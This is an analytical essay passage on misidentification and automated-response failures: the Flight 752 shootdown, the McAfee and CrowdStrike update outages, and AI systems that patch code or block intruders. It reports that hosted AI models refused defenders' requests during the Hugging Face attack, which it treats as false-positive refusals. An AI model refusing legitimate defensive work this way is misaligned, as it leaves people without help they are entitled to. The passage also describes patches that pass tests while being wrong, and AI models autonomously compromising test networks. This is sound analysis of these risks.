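### What the wrong bearing could not hide

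A rotated display changes only an object's apparent direction. Flight 752 was climbing away from an airport south-east of the Tor and heading north-west, at about 315 degrees. Adding the 105-degree rotation gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, so the screen would have shown the aircraft heading roughly north-east, as if from Iraq towards Tehran.

The misalignment would not have changed how the airliner's speed and climb appeared on the screen, and a climbing object does not look much like an incoming cruise missile. The Canadian team could not find out how precisely this Tor displayed altitude, so it is uncertain how clearly the operator could have seen the climb.

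The airliner's transponder was working, but the identification equipment on Russian-made units may use a different radio band from the one civil aircraft use. Some Tors have a camera that might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether this unit had either device working, or what the operator did to identify the target besides trying to call the centre.

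### The Canadian objections

The Government of Canada's team accepted the core of Iran's account. It thought the misalignment was likely, found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and found no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. But it objected that these facts do not explain how a military organisation let the errors go uncorrected.

The team thought an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious, because an air defence unit normally exchanges target positions with its superiors, and the Tor's positions would not have matched theirs. The team also doubted Iran's explanation, because a vehicle that drives 100 metres under its own power does not usually need realigning. Realigning would more likely be needed after a journey by trailer with the power off. If the error dated from the unit's arrival at around midnight, it had gone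 unnoticed for six hours.

Earlier flights should also have exposed the error. Nine airliners left the airport before flight 752 that morning, four of them after 04:54, and they would also have appeared to come from Iraq. Under the procedure Iran described, the operator should have reported them to the centre, which could have noticed that the bearings were wrong.

This argument depends on whether the Tor's radar was on. The last of the nine flights left at 05:39, so if the unit was on standby until 06:07, flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have seen. The Canadian team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had sat inactive for more than an hour, and concluded that it had probably been operating throughout. This is plausible, but the published report cites no recorded exchange about an earlier flight. Iran's version at least explains why the operator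 fired on this airliner and on none of the previous four. If the Canadian team is right, the centre may have answered earlier queries without noticing the wrong bearings, and then failed to answer the last one.

The team's complaint about blame does not depend on the standby claim. Iran's investigators said the military's actions were outside their remit, yet described the operator's mistakes in detail. They did not examine the operator's training, the rest of the crew or the officers in charge of the unit. The team had unconfirmed information that the operator may have been an instructor on the Tor. If so, poor training of one junior soldier would be an even weaker explanation. Marc Garneau, Canada's foreign minister, said Iran's report "places all of the blame on people lower down in the structure", according to CTV News' *Report says fatal Flight 752 crash not planned* (2021).

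The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, a separate accident investigation body, was more sceptical that the misalignment had occurred. Its chair, Kathy Fox, said Iran had "provided no evidence to support this scenario", according to The National's *Canada's Transport Safety Board questions Iran's final report*. The board also asked why Iran had kept its airspace open to airliners during a military alert.

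### An open sky over a force on alert

Iran's military had rated the risk of mistaking an airliner for an enemy as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border, high on four air routes in western Iran, and low for departures from Tehran. Controllers emptied the western routes at about 05:15, three hours after the missile attack. Flights continued around Tehran with one precaution: from about 04:00, the military had to approve each departure before the engines started. Flight 752 received its approval at 05:55.

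That precaution could protect an airliner only if someone told the air defence crews which flights to expect. Iran has never shown that anyone gave this crew a list. The partial closure may have increased the danger, because a crew that knew the western routes were empty would have had more reason to suspect an aircraft that seemed to come from the west.

Iran gave pilots no official warning before the shootdown. At 03:40 the US aviation regulator barred American airlines from Tehran's airspace, citing the danger of "miscalculation or misidentification", but it did not send its notices to Ukraine. *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2023), filed at the International Court of Justice by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, cites an allegation that Hajizadeh, the commander of the missile units, asked for the airspace to be closed and was refused. If this is true, he judged the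 danger better than the official risk assessment did.

Closing the airspace reduces the share of radar targets that are airliners. Twenty-one airliners landed at the airport and nine took off that morning before flight 752 left. Including flight 752, there were 31 chances to misidentify an airliner, and there were no enemy missiles to find. With the airliners on the ground, a badly aligned radar, an incompatible transponder and a frightened operator would all have been much less dangerous. Closing the airspace would have caused delays and diversions, which are reversible.

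Iranian officials defended the decision to keep the airspace open by citing their experience of managing civil flights during the eight-year war with Iraq. A country cannot ground its airlines for years, and a long record of safe flights is some evidence that such traffic can be managed. But in 2020 the alert was new, a counterstrike seemed imminent, and closing the airspace for several hours would have covered the most dangerous period. Iran's investigators wrote that departures would have stopped "in the event of a conflict", but Iran had already fired ballistic missiles at American troops, so that condition was too strict to be useful.

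Russian air defences damaged another airliner nearly five years later. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 from Baku was trying to land at Grozny, Russia, when it was damaged by explosions outside the aircraft. The crew flew across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people aboard died. Kazakhstan's investigators reported in February 2025 that metal objects from outside had pierced the aircraft, but did not say whose they were. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian air defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft while Ukrainian drones were in the area. He also mentioned technical faults in the defence system, but did not say whether an air defence crew had misidentified the airliner or had been aiming at a drone. The case is therefore better evidence for closing airspace than for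 any particular account of misidentification.

### When nobody answers

The Tor operator needed the coordination centre's approval to fire. This was a better second check than many, because the centre had information that the operator lacked. According to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, an account of Iran's July 2020 report, the centre had cleared flight 752 for take-off four minutes before the operator tried to report the aircraft. The operator's message did not arrive. If it had, someone at the centre might have recognised both the airliner and the alignment error.

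The requirement to get the centre's consent failed because it was only an order, and the Tor could launch without that consent. When the link failed, the decision fell to the operator, who had already misidentified the aircraft. Iran's investigators wrote that the operator, having received no response, "came to the conclusion that the observed target was a threat". But the centre did not know the operator had asked, so the lack of a response gave no information about the target.

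Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or a clogged network had cut the link. The Canadian team found no sign of jamming and thought it more likely that the network or the staff were overloaded. If so, the check was most likely to fail during a high alert, when there are more messages to handle and nervous crews most need the check.

Binnie reports that Iran's standing order for a lost link was to hold fire unless the command centre authorised an engagement, yet the crew fired. The Patriot battery that lost contact with its command centre in 2003 was free to fire on its own, but its officers held fire. Neither crew did what its rule suggested, so a written default is not enough to control what happens when the link is lost.

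Holding fire was nevertheless the right default. Suppose that p is the chance that the target is a missile, that letting a missile through would kill L people, and that firing at an airliner would kill 176. If the interceptor always hits, firing saves lives on average only when:

p > 176 ÷ (176 + L)

To justify firing, the operator would need to be about 90% sure that the target was a missile if it would kill 20 people, and 98% sure if it would kill only the Tor's own crew of four. An operator who had just misread a target's direction, could not reach the centre and knew that airliners were using a nearby airport had no good grounds for such confidence. The operator may well have seen the risk differently, because attackers usually try to destroy air defences first. Commanders therefore have reason to settle the rule before an alert, when no one's life depends on it.

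The main objection to holding fire is that an enemy could disarm the defence by jamming its radios. A second, independent link would reduce that risk. Commanders could also require a crew that gets no answer to hold fire while airliners are flying, but allow it to fire at an object that is clearly attacking once it has confirmation that the airspace is closed. Regular test messages would reveal a failed link before a target appeared, and controllers could then stop take-offs near the unit. A lock that needed a code from the centre would enforce the rule more firmly, but it would leave the crew defenceless in a real attack if the link failed.

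### The dispute in 2026

Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, although Hajizadeh later admitted he had known within hours that one probably had. Bulldozers cleared the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly. In April 2023 an Iranian military court reportedly convicted ten people and sentenced the Tor's commander to 13 years in prison. The court did not try the senior officials responsible for the night's operation, and the four governments called the trial a sham.

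Those governments have brought two cases. In July 2023 they sued Iran at the International Court of Justice under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction in January 2025, which suspended the proceedings on the merits (International Court of Justice, 2025). PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*, kept by the victims' families, listed no ruling on that challenge as of August 2026.

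The second case is before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. It concerns the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In March 2025 the council rejected Iran's objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice the following month. In its application, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran concedes that its forces misidentified the flight and fired "without obtaining authorisation", but denies that it breached the treaties. The four governments filed their reply on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). The ICAO case is on hold until the court decides the appeal.

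ICAO has also changed its rules for accident investigations, which had left Iran to investigate a shootdown by its own military. PS752 Justice reports that in March 2026 the council adopted an amendment on conflicts of interest and the independence of investigators. It takes effect on 23 November 2028.

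## Security software that disabled the computers it protected

A Patriot or Tor missile system can endanger only what comes within its range, but security software can do harm wherever it is installed, because each new detection rule goes to every customer. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update that misidentified part of Windows as a virus. In July 2024 an update from another security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was not a misidentification, because the software failed before it could classify anything.

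### McAfee, 21 April 2010: a system file in quarantine

Antivirus software compares files and running programs with descriptions of known malware. McAfee sent its customers a new set of descriptions almost every day. It released version 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks system files and memory.

On many computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, McAfee's software mistook svchost.exe for a virus. Svchost.exe is a genuine Windows file that runs many of the system's background services, including networking. BetaNews' *One very false positive* explains that malware often poses as one of these services, so antivirus software has to examine svchost.exe when it searches for a rogue service. McAfee's description of the virus was too broad to distinguish it from the real file, much as Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include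 a descending Tornado jet.

The software blocked the file and, on some machines, quarantined or deleted it. The computers restarted repeatedly and lost their network connections. In *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (2010), written that day for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, Bruneau noted that McAfee's central management tool had spread the bad update faster across company networks. The tool could not undo the update because the damaged computers were offline. A technician usually had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and copy the missing file back. Some machines also could not read a USB stick.

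McAfee had removed the update from its corporate download servers by 1:56 p.m. Eastern time, almost five hours after releasing it, according to a company statement reproduced by Krebs on Security (2010). It never published a count of the affected machines, but said the error had hit less than 0.5% of its business accounts. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reported outside guesses as high as 300,000 computers. That is exactly 0.5% of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed, so whoever made the guess may have applied McAfee's percentage to its users. But one account can cover thousands of computers, and InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* reported that a single multinational had 50,000 PCs stuck restarting.

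About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries, and some postponed elective surgery, according to CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem*. Patients with gunshot wounds and other potentially fatal injuries could still get in. Police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars.

McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. *Follow-up* (2010), on the blog 404 Tech Support, gives more detail from a question-and-answer session with a McAfee engineer. A colleague with about 15 years at the company had altered the test setup to match a government defence customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back. The tests therefore missed the problem on Windows XP Service Pack 3. This is one attendee's report, but it fits McAfee's public explanation.

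The software produced a false positive, and staff had mistakenly left the test setup altered. The company had also built a distribution system that couldn't quickly recall a bad file, because it sent copies to many servers and had no central one to shut down.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024: the twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected computer. Part of the sensor is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike updates the sensor either by releasing a new version, which contains new code, or by sending "Rapid Response Content", which contains only patterns for the existing code to look for. Rapid Response Content lets the company react quickly to new methods of attack.

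In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new type of pattern for spotting attacks that abuse named pipes, which programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. The file that defined the new type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The first four patterns of this type, released in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.
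3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one of them required a specific match in the 21st field.
4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, into memory that did not hold the data it needed.
5. Windows crashed.

This kind of mistake in kernel code stops the whole machine, whereas an ordinary application with the same mistake can close and restart while the rest of the computer keeps working.

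The mismatch got past five safeguards:

| Safeguard | Why it missed the mismatch | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the sensor | Nothing compared the 21 defined fields with the 20 values supplied | The build process checks that the numbers agree |
| Automated tests | The test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests try a specific value in every field |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern matched any value | Every new pattern gets a test of its own |
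| Content Validator, which checks patterns before release | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values | It checks patterns against the number of values actually supplied |
| The sensor itself | It had no bounds check, a test that an item exists before the program reads it | Engineers added one |

The bounds check alone would have prevented the crash. The validator relied on the same incorrect definition as the pattern it examined, so it could only confirm that the two agreed. The four earlier releases were also poor evidence of safety, because none of them had used the missing field.

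In *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), Microsoft confirmed from crash reports that CrowdStrike's driver had tried to read invalid memory. Microsoft did not trace how the update had caused this, so the explanation about the 21 fields comes from CrowdStrike alone. CrowdStrike had an interest in how the failure was explained, but its account is hardly self-serving, since it reported that five of its own safeguards had failed.

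### Why the update went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to Rapid Response Content, so a hospital that kept its sensors two versions behind would still have received the faulty patterns within minutes if its version was 7.11 or later.

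CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the patterns because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. It also stresses that Rapid Response Content is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver", which is accurate and probably explains why the content received less scrutiny. But a driver can crash a computer by reading bad data as well as by running bad code, and CrowdStrike's release process did not account for this.

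There was also no obvious emergency. CrowdStrike described the update as a routine one to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Delaying it for a few hours on most machines would have done very little harm.

### Withdrawn in 78 minutes

The update went live at 04:09 UTC and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that were switched off or offline for those 78 minutes escaped. It was shortly after midnight in New York, which must have spared many office PCs, but not the ones that hospitals and airports run all night. In 2010, McAfee released its update before many organisations on the American west coast had started work. In both cases, the timing happened to limit how many computers received the update, as a staged rollout would.

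Withdrawing the update protected only machines that had not yet received it, because the others had already saved the bad file to disk. When those machines restarted, Falcon's driver, which loads early to catch malware that also loads early, read the file and crashed again. Many machines never stayed up long enough to fetch a correction. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google* describes the standard repair as starting each computer in safe mode and deleting the file.

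So a vendor needs to be able both to stop sending a bad update and to reverse it on machines that already have it. CrowdStrike stopped sending its update in little more than an hour, but reversing it took days. By 29 July, the company counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was essentially complete.

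Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million machines. That is less than 1% of all Windows computers, but CrowdStrike's customers include many large organisations that run critical services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

### What happened in hospitals

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association said the effects varied widely. Some hospitals noticed little or nothing, while others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients, according to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, lost the use of 45,000 computers, and its staff went back to paper records.

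The best attempt to measure the damage nationally is a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* by researchers at the University of California San Diego. They scanned hospitals' networks over the internet and looked for services that stopped responding around the time of the faulty update. They found disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they could examine, or about a third. More than 200 of the interrupted services supported patient care directly, for instance by giving staff access to health records. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* also cites the figure of 759 hospitals.

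The method can undercount or overcount failures. An outside scan cannot detect computers without a public internet address, such as one at a nurses' station, so it must have missed many failures. It also could not establish which hospitals used CrowdStrike, and an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud service that same night may have caused some of the failures it found, so I would be wary of treating the number as a count of hospitals hit by CrowdStrike.

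The study also did not measure what happened to patients. A service that stops responding may cause a dangerous delay or a few hours of paperwork.

### Fast updates against simultaneous failure

Vendors hurry to release new rules because a computer may be open to an attack until it receives the rule that would stop it. In *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, Prince (2010) quotes Jason Miller of Shavlik Technologies, who warned that the longer administrators wait to install new definitions, the more exposed their users are. Miller recommended testing each update first but doubted that every company could keep up, since vendors often released several a day.

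McAfee's record allows a rough estimate of what haste costs. 404 Tech Support reckoned that a failure on this scale had happened once in about four years. At nearly one update a day, that is about one in 1,400. If the bad one disabled 0.5% of machines, then the average number disabled per update was:

0.005 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 3.6 machines per million

If infecting a computer does as much harm as disabling it, delaying every update by a few hours would be a mistake if attackers used those hours to infect more than about four machines per million that the update would have protected. That is a low threshold, so McAfee's haste was defensible on averages alone.

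The average doesn't show that the failures all happen at once. IEEE Spectrum reports an estimate that each PC needed about 30 minutes of manual work. For the multinational with 50,000 broken PCs, that comes to 25,000 hours, or about six working weeks for a hundred technicians. The same number of failures spread over four years would take as many hours to fix, but no hospital would have to turn patients away. Spare computers don't help if they run the same software and have received the same update.

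A staged rollout limits this kind of failure at the price of a short delay. If CrowdStrike had begun with 1% of the machines, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The first group has to include machines that the fault affects, though. If a share s of all machines would fail, and the vendor picks n of them at random for the first stage, then:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

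The CrowdStrike fault could crash practically any Windows machine with a recent sensor, so ten test machines would almost certainly have revealed it. The McAfee fault was harder to catch. According to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010), it apparently affected only one version of Windows, and only if a scanning setting, off by default, had been turned on. If 0.5% of machines were vulnerable, a random group of 100 would have had a 39% chance of including one, and a group of 1,000 would have had more than a 99% chance.

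Customers can stage updates themselves. One administrator who commented on Bruneau's account had a test group that received McAfee's updates before the rest of the organisation, and said this had served them well. Others wait a few hours to see whether anyone else reports trouble, which the Gartner analyst John Pescatore called prudent. 404 Tech Support described that approach as letting "somebody else suffer" and asked what would happen if everybody did it. Everyone would then find the fault at the same time, when the waiting period ended. A vendor avoids this by choosing which customers receive an update first.

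Releasing an update in stages is harder when an attack spreads across the world in an hour, because the attack also disables many machines at once. A vendor needs some way to shorten the stages in an emergency, and may want to use it more often if AI systems start writing patches very quickly. But running the update on a few hundred machines for even a few minutes would have exposed CrowdStrike's error.

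### What McAfee and CrowdStrike changed

McAfee promised more checks on any update that touched critical system files, according to AFP's *McAfee* (2010). The engineer at the question-and-answer session described three rounds of testing before each release, a lab where customers could submit their standard setup, and a list of critical Windows files that the software should never treat as malware. The list addresses the 2010 fault most directly, because it would protect svchost.exe even if a description were too broad and the tests missed the error. IEEE Spectrum's writer recalled similar promises from McAfee after another false positive in 2008.

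CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content in stages. New patterns go first to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger ones, with a pause at each stage to check for crashes or a jump in false positives. If something goes wrong, the company stops and rolls the update back. Customers can also choose when and where to install the content, which they could not do in 2024, but those who wait for weeks will miss the protection the updates provide.

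### Moving security tools out of the kernel

Microsoft focused on the kernel. Security companies put drivers there because a driver can monitor activity across the whole system, start before most malware does, and resist attackers' attempts to disable it. Some also do it for speed. But a fault in the driver can crash the computer. CrowdStrike said in August 2024 that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver.

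Four months after the outage, Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative to make Windows harder to break and easier to repair. Microsoft now expects the security companies in its partner programme to release all product updates gradually and monitor the effects. It has also added a recovery feature that lets computers download a repair even when they cannot start, which deals with the problem that made both outages so slow to fix.

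The larger change is a new Windows platform that lets security products run in user mode, where ordinary applications run. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview for security companies, starting in July 2025. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), which describes it as "reducing reliance" on kernel components. That wording does not rule out products keeping some of their code in the kernel. *Microsoft cierra el kernel de Windows a los antivirus* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Defender, ESET's products and CrowdStrike's Falcon all have dates for the move. A few days after the release, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) described the migration as just beginning.

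If Falcon's faulty code had been running in user mode in 2024, the sensor would probably have crashed and left Windows running. The computer would have been unprotected for a while, but it could have downloaded a fix. Running in user mode would not have prevented the McAfee outage. A security product must be able to quarantine files wherever it runs, and Windows XP would have failed without svchost.exe whether kernel code or an ordinary application removed it.

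## AI systems that patch software and block intruders

The McAfee and CrowdStrike updates contained only descriptions of attacks for existing software to look for. By contrast, some AI systems introduced since 2025 look for flaws in programs and write repairs. Others watch networks for intruders and may be able to disconnect an account or a computer without human approval. A bad repair can break a working program, and a mistaken block can lock a hospital's staff out of its records.

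### Finding flaws, repairing them and cutting off intruders

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for such systems, from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that the finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks drawn from real open-source programs. The organisers had planted most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones. A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and left the program working.

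Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest. The 43 are 68% of all the planted flaws and 80% of those found, although DARPA describes them as 68% of the flaws identified. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower percentages because it counts 70 known flaws, probably including some in five tasks that the organisers did not score. It reports that patching a flaw took 45 minutes on average.

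The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them, all in programs written in Java. They patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language in which a small mistake can corrupt a computer's memory. The organisers advertised a cost of $152 per task, but they counted any successful submission as a task, including an input that merely triggers a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. After the contest, finalists competing for a bonus fund of $1.4 million found another 83 flaws in real software by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

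Google DeepMind's CodeMender, announced in October 2025, repairs new flaws and rewrites old code so that a whole class of flaw cannot occur. It contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google later connected it to OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to find those that cause crashes. Those programs' maintainers, many of them volunteers, can now receive a proposed patch with a flaw report.

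In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public for fear of misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that May, reports that Anthropic and these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Anthropic later announced plans to shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patched software installed.

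Automatic blocking long predates AI agents. Websites follow a fixed rule when they lock an account after several wrong passwords, and security software can suspend an account or isolate a computer from the rest of its network. An AI agent can also investigate before it acts, reading logs and judging whether a login belongs to an intruder, and then choose a response. In *Cyber Shield* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes its programme to build agents for detection, analysis and response, which are meant to protect government networks and critical infrastructure. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cautioned in September 2026 that this kind of defence was not ready to be relied on.

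### The case for acting without approval

Anthropic argues that people have become the slowest part of the defence. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, its public dashboard showed 97 of 1,596 flaws patched (Openwall, 2026). Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Until a flaw is patched, attackers with a similar model could find and exploit it.

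These figures make the maintainers look slower than they were. The customary 90 days for a fix had not run out, and Anthropic thought it had probably missed some patches. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's list of findings, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so part of the delay was in the reporting. The security writer Bruce Schneier called the data fishy in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Comparing two weeks with the contest's 45 minutes is also unfair, since no maintainer had to review, release or install the contest patches.

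People have since become much faster at patching software with AI's help. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026. The head of the NCSC gave that figure in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

The other half of the case concerns the speed of attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company for the first time. The institute then built a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models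 compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that the institute running the test had not seen in its earlier cyber ranges. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

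These attacks take hours, whereas a Patriot crew has only seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, an attack that began at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:24 the next morning, and at its fastest pace it would end before midnight. A company whose security staff work only in the daytime could lose its network overnight. A company with a night shift might have several hours to respond, but only if it noticed the intruder early.

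The test cannot show how early that would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking. An attacker who had to avoid notice would probably work more slowly, giving a watchful defender more time.

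Reports of real attacks support the concern about speed. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, with attackers working faster and on a larger scale. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, should therefore stop or slow many of these attacks without giving a machine the power to disconnect anyone.

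Chismon concluded that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because defence differs from attack. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware reports back, but a defender often gets no such signal. A failed defensive action also damages the live system it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker usually loses little from a failed attack. Chismon is right about the damage mistakes can do, but a rule covering every action seems too strict. Making a suspicious user log in again does almost no harm, while waiting until morning for a person to approve it could allow serious damage.

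### A thousand harmless events for ten malicious ones

The arithmetic behind Axelsson's overloaded security officer also applies to automatic blocking. Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 10 of them are malicious. Suppose also that a detector again catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Software that acts on every flag would block about 1,000 harmless events to stop 10 malicious ones. This is worthwhile only if letting a malicious event through is at least 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That could easily be true if a mistaken block delays an office worker by ten minutes, since one intruder can cripple a company. Even then, at ten minutes each, clearing the mistaken blocks would take the help desk 167 hours every day. Having people approve each block first would not solve the problem,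 because reviewing the 1,010 flags at five minutes each would take 84 hours, more than ten people's full working day.

A better design judges accounts instead of single events. Say the million events come from 10,000 accounts with 100 events each, and one intruder with a stolen account causes all ten malicious events. If false flags occur independently, the result depends heavily on how many flags an account must collect in a day before the software blocks it:

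| Flags needed | Harmless accounts blocked per day | Chance that a blocked account is the intruder's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 952 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 46 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 40% |

The intruder's account would almost certainly collect three flags, so it would still be blocked under the stricter rule. But the intruder could act at least three times before the block, and one who spread the work across ten stolen accounts would escape. In practice, false flags also cluster. An administrator who moves thousands of files to a new server may set off dozens in an hour, and the administrator's account is one of those the company needs most.

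Evidence from practice still supports combining weak signals. When an attacker probed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, each probe was too minor for the company's staff to escalate, according to SANS, a security training organisation. A rule that added the probes together might have raised the alarm earlier.

Contest results are weak evidence of how a system would cope when only one event in 100,000 is malicious, as in the invented company. Systems in the AI Cyber Challenge also had to judge 13 security alerts, of which eight were genuine, so a system that treated every alert as genuine would have been right 62% of the time.

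During the attack on Hugging Face, automated refusals also hindered the defenders. The company's staff asked AI models hosted by other companies for help, but the models refused, so the staff switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. The refusals were probably false positives, since a defender studying an attack has to ask many of the same questions as an attacker. SANS advises companies to test a substitute model in advance instead of relying on a process for requesting exceptions.

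Chismon warns that a patch can take down remote access and a firewall rule can stop part of a business, but doesn't tie either example to a particular incident. McAfee's quarantine of a Windows file in 2010 is much firmer evidence of the harm that faulty automatic containment can cause.

### Patches that pass the tests

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, if an image viewer crashes when a caption is longer than 255 characters, a patch could stop the crash by making the viewer reject every captioned image. The patch would pass the tests if none of the test images had a caption, and users would find out later that they could not open their captioned pictures. A patch can also be too narrow, blocking only the input that revealed the flaw and leaving other ways to trigger it.

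The AI Cyber Challenge guarded against narrow patches. In the semifinal, a team had to submit each patch with an input it had found that triggered the flaw. In the final, the organisers tested every patch against the inputs all the teams had found. They made the change to help teams that were better at repairing flaws than finding them, but it also meant that a patch had to block attacks its author had never seen.

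Zhang and colleagues explain that the scoring was more lenient about mistakes. A team whose submissions were right only half the time lost about 6% of its score on a task, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Submissions earned fewer points as time passed, falling to half at the last minute, so teams had good reason to hurry. These rules suited a contest meant to encourage new techniques, but a software company that released patches on the same terms would soon lose its customers.

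The total of 43 patched flaws includes every flaw that at least one of the seven systems patched and leaves out the patches that failed, so it cannot serve as an error rate. The organisers could also check the systems' results more easily than a real maintainer can, because they had planted the flaws and knew where they were.

Even rare errors matter at the present volume of patches. The rough estimate for McAfee's updates was one disastrous release in 1,400. If patches went wrong as often, a project that released a thousand a month without further checks would have a disaster about every six weeks. Most bad patches would do far less damage than McAfee's bad update did, but a fault that changes a program's results could go unnoticed for much longer than one that stops the program from starting.

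CodeMender uses a second AI tool to check whether the repaired code still behaves as before. In Google's tests, CodeMender also corrected compilation failures that its own changes had caused. The check is weaker if the second tool shares the first model's mistaken assumptions, as CrowdStrike's validator shared the wrong count of input fields. SecurityBrief reports that human researchers review every CodeMender patch before Google submits it to an outside project.

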